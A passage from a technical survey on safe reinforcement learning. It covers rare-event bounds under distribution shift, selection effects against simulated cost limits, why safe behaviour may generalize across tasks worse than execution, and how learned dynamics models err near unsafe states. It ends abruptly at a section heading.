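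### Bounds for rare events

Engineers rarely know exactly how conditions will change, but they may be able to limit how different the new distribution is. Relative entropy is a common measure of this difference. If $P$ is the distribution in training and $Q$ the distribution in new conditions, it is

$$R(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which an outcome has become more likely. For the Gaussian shift of 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.125.

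A relative entropy of 0.125 only loosely limits the probability of rare events. Among all distributions $Q$ with that relative entropy, the worst one raises the violation probability from 0.135% to about 4.8%. It makes every disturbance above 3 about 35 times as likely and all the others about 5% less likely. Since so few disturbances exceed 3, the large factor there barely affects the average of $\log(dQ/dP)$. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the worst case is about 1.5%, more than 14,000 times as high. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens in general. Bounding rare events requires control over all the moments of $\log(dQ/dP)$, and relative entropy is only its mean.

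Rényi divergence provides this control. Write $w$ for the factor $dQ/dP$. For an order $\alpha>1$, the divergence is

$$R_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{\log\mathbb{E}_P[w^{\alpha}]}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

Raising the factor to a high power gives great weight to outcomes that have become many times more likely, even if they are rare. Atar and colleagues derived a bound on the probability of any event $A$ from this measure, and Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, developed it further. For every $\alpha>1$,

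$$\log Q(A)\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)\log P(A)+(\alpha-1)\,R_\alpha(Q\|P).$$

A higher order brings the first term closer to the old log probability but usually makes the second term larger, so an intermediate order gives the best bound. For the Gaussian shift, $R_\alpha$ is 0.125 at every order, and the best order is about 7.3, where the bound limits the violation probability to 0.73%, not far above the true value of 0.62%. The distribution that reached 4.8% has a Rényi divergence of about 0.42 at this order, so Rényi divergence distinguishes two shifts with the same relative entropy.

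Dupuis and colleagues also bound how quickly the logarithm of a rare probability can change as a parameter moves. When the parameter is the mean of a standard normal disturbance, the bound is $\sqrt{-2\log P(A)}$ per unit of shift. For the event that the disturbance exceeds 3, which has probability 0.00135, the bound is 3.6 and the true rate is 3.3. The older Cramér–Rao bound gives 27, which is too loose to be useful. In the same units, expected reward changes at a rate of only 0.02.

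These are upper bounds on how bad a shift could be, and the actual effect may be smaller. They apply equally to rare task failures and rare constraint violations. Dupuis and colleagues point out that their bound becomes trivial once the relative entropy exceeds $-\log P(A)$, because it then guarantees only that the new probability is at most 1. In the Gaussian example, this happens at a shift of about 3.6. Using the bounds also requires some knowledge of how the tails differ, and data on tails are scarce. Birrell and colleagues illustrate this with 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, very few of which are extreme.

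### A policy with no room for error

A binding constraint creates an asymmetry between cost and reward even when violations are common. If a trained policy's expected cost return is exactly at its limit, and new conditions are as likely to raise it as to lower it, it will exceed the limit about half the time, however small the changes are. If the changes follow a normal distribution, starting one standard deviation below the limit reduces the chance of exceeding it from 50% to 16%, and starting two below reduces it to 2.3%. The same calculation applies to reward, but the expected reward return usually starts some distance above its floor.

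For some kinds of shift, the theory predicts that safety and task performance will move in opposite directions. At a smooth optimum where the constraint binds, small changes to the policy leave $J-\lambda C$ unchanged to a first approximation, so

$$\Delta J\approx\lambda\,\Delta C.$$

Some shifts in dynamics act like small changes to the policy. If a robot's motor responds a little more strongly than the simulated one, the robot behaves as if its policy had chosen slightly faster speeds. Since $\lambda$ is positive, such a shift raises the return whenever it raises cost. The robot arrives sooner and collides more often, so only safety fails. A weaker motor reduces both collisions and return, but the return probably won't fall as far as the floor. The approximation doesn't cover shifts such as icy sidewalks, which can make every available policy worse on both measures.

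The one-half argument doesn't apply when the limit has slack, as it seems to have had in the street simulations of Wu and colleagues. It also assumes symmetric changes. If cost is lower in the simulator than in reality, it will exceed the limit more than half the time after deployment. If the designers made the simulator harsher than reality, that will happen less than half the time. The argument also doesn't account for the size of a violation. An agent whose expected cost rises from 25 to 25.1 has broken its limit, but few people would call that a serious loss of safety.

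Designers can create slack by training in simulation with a stricter limit than the one that applies in use. Tangri and Calliess show that the policy then meets the real limit if the slack is at least as large as their bound on the simulator's effect on constraint cost. The policy loses some return because the stricter limit rules out some rewarding policies.

### Policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes

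Training compares many policies and keeps one that scores well in the simulator. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it, so the chosen policy's score tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. In one of its examples, three options have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

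A safety limit selects for errors in the same way. Suppose a policy's true expected cost is 1.2 against a limit of 1, and the simulator's estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The policy passes only if the simulator underestimates its cost by at least 0.2, which has a 16% chance of happening. If engineers try ten such policies with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. Every policy that passes is unsafe, and the average estimated cost of those policies is about 0.9.

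Real simulator errors are rarely independent. If the simulator underestimates every policy's cost by the same amount, choosing between policies doesn't increase the error. But training can exploit errors that depend on the agent's behavior. If simulated tires grip too well on sharp turns, training will favor policies that take sharp turns fast. Retesting the chosen policy in new simulated episodes won't reveal this, because the tires still grip too well. Retesting only removes the error that comes from running too few episodes.

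Selection also inflates the simulated return, because training picks policies with high simulated returns. The mechanism therefore predicts that both return and cost will be worse than simulated, and safety fails first only if the cost errors are larger or the cost limit is closer. The effect is strongest when the candidates' true values are similar, and Smith and Winkler's simulations show less disappointment when those values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some wrong figures, but this pattern remained. The effect is also small when the simulator is accurate, because there is little error to exploit.

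Tangri and Calliess avoid this selection effect by testing each new policy on data from the real environment that were not used to train or choose it. The data come from an older policy known to be safe. To estimate the new policy's cost before it has acted, their method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the older one did.

### How many safe episodes are enough

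Rare violations are also hard to measure. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

which is known as the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, an agent needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. If one violation occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

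The episodes must be independent, so 30,000 runs through the same 50 street scenes reveal little about a dangerous scene that isn't among them. The episodes must also come from the conditions being assessed. In the Gaussian example, a shift of 0.5 would raise a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, so a perfect record in training is much weaker evidence of safety after the shift. The rule isn't needed when violations are common, since a few hundred episodes are enough to estimate a rate of 20% reasonably well.

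The rule also doesn't apply directly to a limit on average cost, where the amount of data needed depends on the slack, meaning how far the policy's average cost is below the limit. Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the expected number of real episodes their test needs before it approves a policy. When costs vary a lot between episodes, this number grows roughly with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack requires about four times as many episodes. Their test can't be expected to approve a policy exactly at its limit with any finite amount of data.

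A drop in reward is often much easier to detect than a rise in violations. In the Gaussian example, the reward has a standard deviation of 2, so the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.2. The drop from 100 to 99 would be five standard errors, which is a clear result if the training average is well known. But 100 episodes in the new conditions have a 54% chance of containing no violations, even though violations have become 4.6 times as likely. A small study of this agent would therefore often show a decline in task performance but no decline in safety.

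## Why safe execution may be harder to carry over to new tasks than execution itself

An agent can also fail when its surroundings stay the same and only its task changes, as when a delivery robot gets an address it never visited in training. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety then carries over less well than execution, even if the agent behaved perfectly on every training task. They reason that the relationship between a task and its safe execution can be more complex than that between a task and its execution alone.

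### A bench in the way

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of an open square and its goal is 20 meters away. To reach the goal, it only needs the goal's direction. If the goal moves one degree to the left, so does the correct heading.

If a bench stands 10 meters straight ahead and the robot must stay at least a meter from its center, the direct path is still safe for goals more than 5.7 degrees to either side. For a goal behind the bench and slightly left of its center, the shortest safe path starts 5.7 degrees to the left. For a goal slightly right of center, it starts 5.7 degrees to the right. Moving the goal by a fifth of a degree can therefore change the heading of the shortest safe path by more than 11 degrees. A robot that had learned the heading for one goal on each side and averaged the two for a goal in between would drive into the bench.

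With more benches, there are more places where the best route switches from one side of a bench to the other. If the benches move, the robot also needs their positions relative to its path.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. It is 1 for the direct heading and infinite for the safe one, because the safe heading jumps. Functions with high Lipschitz constants are generally harder to learn from examples, since the output for one input is a weaker guide to the output for a nearby input.

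### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues study agents that learn to copy a teacher on training tasks and then get tasks they have never seen. They compare a student of a safe teacher with a student of a teacher that ignores safety, and measure how far each student's actions are from its own teacher's. They compare actions rather than rewards because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable. Safety can mean avoiding a set of banned states or limiting the loss of reward when something disturbs the system, but the theorem covers only the second.

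The system is linear:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's deviation from where it should be, $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The agent tries to minimize the penalty

$$\sum_t \big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big).$$

The matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting how much each kind of deviation matters. $R$ sets the penalty on effort and stays fixed. The best response is linear in the deviation, $u_t=Kx_t$, so a student must learn which matrix $K$ goes with each $Q$. The unsafe teacher uses $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, which minimizes the expected penalty when disturbances are random and average zero. The safe teacher uses $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, which minimizes the penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Control engineers call this $H_\infty$-robustness.

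Write $\|M\|$ for the largest factor by which a matrix $M$ can stretch a vector. The main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

It needs three assumptions:

- The system must be very stable without any control. The condition can be written as $\|A\|<1/\big(1+\sqrt2\,(1+\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)\big)$, which is never more than 0.41, so more than half of any deviation must disappear by itself at each step.
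- $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$. The system then splits into independent one-dimensional systems.
- The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly one of these small systems combines the slowest natural recovery, the strongest controls and the cheapest effort. In at least one system that attains this $\alpha$, deviations must persist to some degree and disturbances must have an effect.

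The proof bounds the two Lipschitz constants separately. $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ comes from the solution of a matrix equation, the Riccati equation. The stability assumption ensures that repeated substitution into this equation pulls different candidate solutions together, so a small change in $Q$ can move the solution only a little. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})\le 2\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\,\big(1+2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big).$$

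For $K_{\text{safe}}$, it is enough to find one place where it changes quickly. Take one of the one-dimensional systems, with coefficients $a$, $b$, $d$ and $r$, a task weight $q$ and a response $u=kx$. A sustained disturbance builds up like a geometric series, and the worst penalty per unit of squared disturbance is

$$\Gamma(q,k)=d^2\,\frac{q+rk^2}{(1-|a+bk|)^2}.$$

When $q$ is small, the best $k$ has size $|b|q/\big(r(1-|a|)\big)$, so its slope in $q$ is $|b|/\big(r(1-|a|)\big)$. In the full system, the worst of the small systems determines the worst-case penalty. Slutzky and colleagues construct a task for which only one small system is the worst, so the robust controller has to use the one-dimensional solution for that system. The slope of this solution is therefore a lower bound on $\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})$, and comparing it with the upper bound on $\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$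 gives the theorem.

### How much the theorem proves

Slutzky and colleagues emphasize that the coefficient in the theorem can be arbitrarily large. This happens only as $\|A\|$ approaches zero, when the system recovers so well by itself that the ordinary controller hardly acts and therefore hardly changes between tasks. They also acknowledge that the coefficient is sometimes below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the safe mapping is steeper.

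In one dimension, the steepest slope of the robust controller is exactly $1+1/|a|$ times that of the ordinary one, so it is always more than twice as steep. If $a=0.2$ and $b=r=1$, the ratio is 6, although the theorem guarantees only a ratio of at least 0.83.

But steepness is only part of what makes a function hard to learn. In the same example, as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, the size of the ordinary controller's response $k$ rises gradually from 0 to 0.10. The robust controller's response rises to 0.20 by the time $q$ reaches 0.16 and then stays there, because a response of 0.20 cancels the whole deviation in one step and a stronger one would overshoot. The safe response is therefore identical for every task across 84% of the range of $q$, and a student would find it hard to get wrong there. A mapping with a high Lipschitz constant is steep somewhere, but it may be easy to learn nearly everywhere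 else.

Slutzky and colleagues say they rely on earlier literature for the link between Lipschitz constants and generalization. They also say their theory leaves out banned states, tasks that change how heavily effort is penalized, and errors from limited data on each training task.

### The experiments

Slutzky and colleagues first estimated both Lipschitz constants in random systems with four and eight dimensions. The safe mapping was consistently steeper, even when the systems violated the theorem's assumptions. They then trained students in three settings to test whether the difference matters for actual learners. In the table, errors for the linear systems and the quadcopter are squared errors relative to the size of the teacher's output, multiplied by 10,000. Errors for customer records are the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's.

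| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, student learns $K$ directly | Ignores safety | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| Linear system, student learns from sampled actions | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Withstands wind | 0.71 | 194 |
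| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The linear systems in the table have ten dimensions. For direct learning, Slutzky and colleagues generated 80,000 tasks and kept a fifth for testing. The safe teacher's student had an error of 1,266, which means its matrix was typically off by about 36% of its size, compared with 4% for the unsafe teacher's student. So the safe mapping was much harder to learn here than the flat stretch in the one-dimensional example would suggest, possibly because the robust controller depends on which disturbance is the worst, and with ten dimensions, a small change in the task can change which one that is. In 20 dimensions, the safe teacher's student also had a higher error on the training tasks (188 against 46), so part of its difficulty there was fitting the training data.

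The quadcopter experiment is closer to the bench example. A simulated drone had to fly to a target while avoiding 25 forbidden cubes, or while an adversary pushed it with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. Students learned from 30 targets and were tested on 10 others. On the new targets, the typical error was 5% of the action's size for the student of the unsafe teacher, 12% for the student that had to avoid cubes and 14% for the student that had to withstand pushes. The cubes were in the same places for every target, but the student's input contained only the drone's state and the target's position, so it had to learn from the demonstrations how the cubes should alter each route.

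In the last setting, GPT-5.2 filled in customer records in a simulated web browser, and a much smaller language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learned to copy it. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had seven rules in its instructions, such as warning the user before saving personal data and before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. Its student never saw the rules and had to infer them from demonstrations of 24 kinds of task. On six new kinds, that student's error rate rose by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the student of the unsafe version. Some rules apply only to certain records, such as those with a due date before the start date, so a new task could require a warning that few demonstrations contained.

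All three settings support the claim that safe behavior is harder to imitate on new tasks. They are weaker evidence that safety fails before task competence, because imitation error does not separate the two. A drone that strays from its safe teacher's actions might enter a cube, miss the target or take a slightly different route that is just as safe. In the customer records, an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's text exactly, so a reworded warning counted as an error, just as a missing one did. The results would be more direct evidence if they included how often the safe teacher's students completed new tasks and how often they broke the rules.

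Slutzky and colleagues also cite earlier work as evidence that safety often fails to carry over where execution does. That work includes the diabetes simulations of Kwon and colleagues, which didn't measure the two separately. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. This is plausible, but none of their experiments varied only the number of training tasks, so they don't show how quickly the gap would shrink as tasks were added. They say explicitly that they studied only imitation. An agent that learns by trial and error collides with things and incurs penalties, which may teach it more about hazards than imitating a teacher that always avoids them.

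### One constraint for every task

There is also a strong intuition that safety constraints should carry over to new tasks more reliably than skills do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The robot needs a new skill for each task, but the rule about plates stays the same, so after practicing the rule on a hundred tasks, it should know it better than any single skill.

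Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built an agent on this idea. It first practices where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and learns a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. If failure comes $k$ steps after action $a$ in state $s$, the critic's target is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,k}\big],$$

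where episodes without a failure count as zero. The agent then learns a new task, but the critic rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold $\epsilon$. If every action it considers is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulations:

- A point robot with noisy movements had to get past two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a long detour. It fell in 1% of the time while learning.
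- A four-legged robot practiced running at 0.3 meters per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot without a critic fell about three times as often.
- A robotic hand practiced quarter turns of a cube and then had to learn larger turns. It dropped the cube less often than any other method, but a hand without a critic became better at turning it.

So safety knowledge from one task reduced accidents on another. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, and the agents kept training on them, so the experiments don't show how safe the agents would have been on their first attempt. On the cube task, the critic was too cautious, which is closer to a failure at the task than a failure of safety.

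The critic also had a short horizon. With the default settings of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it would reject an action that was certain to cause a fall six steps later, because $0.7^6$ is about 0.12, but accept one if the fall was seven steps away. The short horizon probably helps the critic carry over to new tasks, because whether a robot is about to fall depends mostly on its posture and speed, while whether it will fall in a minute also depends on where it is going. But the critic still depends partly on the task, because it estimates what will happen if the agent continues with a particular policy.

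Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the agent's failure probability stays below the threshold on the new task, but only if the critic is accurate and its training data cover every state and action the new task involves. These assumptions remove much of the problem of generalization. They leave the handling of states and actions outside the data to future work.

Later studies of the idea have had mixed results. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reused policies from old tasks on new ones, treating the task's goal and its safety constraints separately. Its simulated agents visited unsafe states less often than agents trained with competing methods. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) is a more direct test because it transferred learned constraints between two simulated tasks, Goal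 and Push. Constraints learned on Goal were too lenient for Push and led to more violations, while those learned on Push were too strict for Goal and reduced both cost and reward.

Kim and colleagues explain why a learned constraint can be wrong in this way. Their method infers constraints against rewarding behavior that an expert could have chosen but didn't. With demonstrations of only one task, it tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. For example, an expert who only makes sandwiches never opens the dishwasher, so a robot learning from that expert might learn to treat dishwashers as dangerous. Demonstrations of many tasks help distinguish forbidden behavior from behavior that was merely unnecessary.

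### Which constraints carry over

The two arguments are compatible because one is about the rule and the other is about the actions that satisfy it. The rule "do not collide" is the same for every task, but the actions that satisfy it depend on the task. In the quadcopter experiment, the cubes never moved, so the constraint was the same for every target, yet the student of the safe teacher still did worse on new targets. An agent with only a frozen policy has to get the right actions from that policy, so it faces the problem Slutzky and colleagues describe. If an agent can still check its actions against the rule or a critic, it can benefit from the rule being shared.

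How well safe execution carries over to new tasks depends on the constraint. A speed limit carries over easily because a robot can obey it identically on the way to any address. Keeping away from pedestrians is harder because the right maneuver depends on where they are and where the robot is going. How early the robot has to act also matters. A critic with a short horizon can make the robot brake for a stroller, but won't keep it out of an alley too narrow to turn around in.

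A reliable fallback also helps safety carry over to new tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues assume in their proof that every safe state offers some action that leads to another safe state. For a delivery robot on a sidewalk, stopping is usually such an action, so if its critic's safety estimate for a new route is uncertain, the robot can stop, and the likely result is a late delivery. A quadcopter in strong wind can't simply stop, so its response has to be right for the task it is doing.

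Finally, a constraint is less likely to cause trouble if the new task keeps the agent in states familiar from training, or if the direct route never comes near a hazard. In the square with the bench, the agent takes the same heading to a goal well off to one side with or without the safety rule. Safety is then no harder to carry over than execution, and an average over many such goals could hide how the agent performs on the few goals behind the bench.

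## Errors of learned dynamics models near unsafe states

Engineers often have no simulator of the environment where an agent will work, so model-based reinforcement learning learns one from the agent's experience. This learned simulator, or dynamics model, never matches reality exactly. Its errors are probably largest near unsafe states, where the agent has the least data and the physics can change abruptly. If so, predictions of safety cost will be less reliable than predictions of reward.

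The basic procedure, as described by Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a loop:

1. Collect transitions. Each one records a state, an action, the reward, the cost and the next state.
2. Fit a dynamics model $\hat p$, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Inside the model, look for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost return is within the limit.
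4. Run that policy in the real environment, add the new transitions to the data and go back to step 2.

Learned dynamics models are appealing for safety because many of the agent's crashes can happen inside the model. Some agents keep the model after training and use it to plan each move. Others use it to train a policy on simulated episodes and then discard it, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can retain the model's biases.

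### Fifty skids in ten thousand transitions

Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 10,000 transitions in which it braked. In 9,950 of them, the wheels gripped and the robot slowed at 2 m/s². In the other 50, the unsafe transitions, it braked too hard at high speed, the wheels locked, and it slowed at only 1 m/s². These skids are rare because the robot drives cautiously. Each measured deceleration has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s².

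The standard error of an average is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it is 0.010 for the safe transitions and 0.141 for the skids. With equal noise, the ratio depends only on the counts:

$$\sqrt{9950/50}\approx 14.$$

A fairly small number of skids can be enough to make dangerous prediction errors unlikely. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 1.5 meters ahead. The robot needs 2 meters to stop in a skid, which means it slows at 1 m/s². The model would wrongly predict that the robot can stop in time only if it estimated the deceleration at 1.33 m/s² or more. The chance of an error that large is less than 1% if the estimate comes from 50 skids, but 23% if it comes from only five.

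More seriously, the model may not treat skids as a separate case. If it fits one deceleration to all 10,000 transitions, it gets 1.995 m/s² and predicts that the robot will stop after one meter, when in reality the robot hits the pedestrian at 1 m/s. The error makes the unsafe action look safer than it is because nearly all the data come from safe braking. A routine accuracy test would hardly detect this error, since ignoring skids raises the model's average squared error by only 0.5%.

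Neural networks tend to smooth over abrupt changes. *ContactNets* (2020) trained an ordinary network on 20 noisy samples from a simple contact problem with an abrupt change in outcome. The network learned a smooth curve that missed the important features of the true system, while a model with the physics of contact built in did better. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that models that predict one step at a time and ignore contact drift far from reality, because each error feeds into the next prediction. These findings are relevant to unsafe states because collisions and falls involve new contacts, and a skid changes how the wheels grip the ground.

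Some models predict only what the agent needs to earn reward, so they can also leave out facts that matter only for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action.

### How the error reaches the policy

The mistake about skids barely affects the accuracy of the robot's predicted reward. A 400-meter trip at 2 m/s takes 200 seconds, and an emergency stop takes two seconds instead of the predicted one second, so the predicted trip time is off by about half a percent. But the predicted number of collisions is zero, when in fact the robot hits every pedestrian who steps out at that distance.

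The selection effect that Smith and Winkler describe then makes the problem worse. In the faulty model, a policy that drives at 2 m/s near pedestrians meets the cost limit and arrives sooner than a slower policy, so training selects it.

The loop can correct the model's errors, because the robot will skid more often under the new policy and add those skids to its data. But the model improves only after the robot skids, and it won't improve at all if engineers freeze it before deployment.

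### Early penalties for uncertainty

Two methods from 2021 and 2022 tried to make up for these errors during training. Ma and colleagues, whose method is called CAP, started from a version of the simulation lemma for cost and added a penalty to the predicted cost of every step to cover the model's error. For problems with few states, the practical version is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has recorded action $a$ in state $s$. This is the same square-root rule as in the braking example, so an action with 50 records incurs a penalty 14 times that of an action with 9,950.

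Ma and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, a policy that meets the limit in the model very probably meets it in reality too. The penalty in the proof is often so large that no policy qualifies, so CAP raises $\kappa$ after a real episode that exceeds the cost limit and lowers it after one that stays below. Lagrangian training adjusts its price on cost in the same way, but $\kappa$ sets how much the model's uncertainty counts as cost. When there are too many states to count visits, CAP trains several networks, known as an ensemble, and uses the uncertainty in their predictions instead. (As and colleagues later based a penalty on disagreement among randomized simulators.)

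In 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, CAP came close to the best possible return without a single violation during training. The same method without a penalty eventually did as well, but it had the most violations along the way. Ma and colleagues also tested two harder tasks:

- A simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had a speed limit. CAP exceeded it in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lag, which has no dynamics model, reached a similar return only after about 1,000 episodes and exceeded the limit in 108 of them.
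- A simulated race car incurred a cost for every step in which a wheel skidded, and the limit was zero. CAP exceeded it in 93 of about 200 episodes.

The limit of zero on skids is much stricter than the limit on speed, and the car had to learn from images, so skids are not necessarily harder to model than speed.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, concentrated on states that are still safe but from which no action can prevent a violation. They call these states irrecoverable. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in one, even though it hasn't hit anybody yet. Their method, SMBPO, assumes that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state. It then replaces all reward after a violation with a penalty of $F$ per step, where

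$$F>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

The formula comes from requiring that even the best outcome of an unsafe action be worse than the worst outcome of a safe one. An unsafe action earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps and then incurs a penalty of $F$ on every later step, while a safe action can be followed by at least $r_{\min}$ on every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $F$ must be above 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps and above 1.73 if they can take up to 100.

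SMBPO alternates between collecting real episodes, refitting an ensemble of dynamics models, and training a policy on 10-step runs that the ensemble predicts from recorded states. The length is a compromise, because longer runs can reveal more distant crashes but accumulate more prediction error. On four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling (or, for one, without its head touching the ground), SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of several methods without dynamics models, with a fraction of their violations. A higher penalty for violations reduced them further but slowed task learning.

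The penalty works only if the model predicts the fall. For two of the robots, Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the observations because these forces are hard to model. Their theory uses the worst prediction in the ensemble, but in practice they used the average because the worst one seemed to make the agent too cautious. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) takes a more cautious approach. It estimates a distribution of possible future violations and constrains a high quantile of it, which led to fewer training violations than SMBPO on all four tasks tested.

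### Learning from data without violations

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed every unsafe transition from recorded data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting aside 100 unsafe samples per task for a separate check. Three existing algorithms that learn from recorded data, LSPC, CAPS and FISOR, were trained on the remaining data and produced policies that were unsafe on nearly every task.

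Their own method, PROCO, adds a dynamics model and a cost function written by a large language model:

1. The language model reads a description of the constraint and writes a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. The function should recognize all 100 unsafe samples without flagging too much of the safe data.
2. PROCO fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the safe data.
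3. Starting from recorded states, it imagines short runs and keeps those that reach a state marked unsafe.
4. From these runs it learns which recorded states are irrecoverable, using the ensemble's worst prediction.
5. It trains the policy on the real data, with these safety estimates as a guide.

In the table, a reward of 0 is the lowest return in a task's data and 1 is the highest. Xue and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost is at most 1.

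| Algorithm | Mean reward, alone → with PROCO | Mean cost, alone → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 |

The failures of the three original algorithms show how badly an agent can behave when its training data contains no violations. But these algorithms learn their safety estimates directly from the data, so their failures aren't evidence about errors in dynamics models. PROCO's dynamics model had no unsafe transitions to learn from either, and it still helped to find irrecoverable states. Xue and colleagues found that PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when a version of FISOR trained on many unsafe samples classified it as unsafe.

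This counts against a strong version of the scarcity argument. A model can predict dangerous states from familiar ones if the distance between them is short and the physics stays the same. In five of the tasks, for example, the constraint is a speed limit, and the robot follows the same physical laws when it exceeds that limit. The deliberately strict cost function also helped by moving the boundary of danger closer to the data, and safety was poor without that strictness.

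Longer imagined runs made the policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn and the model was less accurate. In the speed-limit tasks, they made no noticeable difference.

### Models that agree on the wrong answer

CAP and PROCO both rely on an ensemble to indicate where predictions are unreliable. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If every network averaged over the skids, they would all predict a deceleration close to 1.995, and the ensemble would wrongly indicate that this prediction was reliable.

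Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a dynamics model of a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement within the model's ensemble stayed low throughout the zone, although the predictions there were wrong. In the example they illustrate, existing safety filters, which override actions the model predicts to be unsafe, intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle.

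Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the car observes a moment later. When recent errors are large, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the most dangerous one. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away in time. They also report significantly fewer failures in simulation and on hardware, with task completion preserved. However, the filter can react only after a wrong prediction, so it responds too late if the dynamics change only at the moment of impact.

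In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use observed errors, because the uncertainty estimates from their fast approximate models are usually too low. They measure the error in the predicted value of the safety constraint, which is more relevant than error in the whole state, and widen the safety margin accordingly. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) instead let the agent switch between planning in the model and acting directly from its policy.

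The guarantees behind such margins hold only on average over time. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of time steps in which the error exceeds the filter's allowance. If the limit is 5%, an episode of 1,000 steps can contain 50 such steps, and all 50 could come just before a collision.

### Few measurements by region

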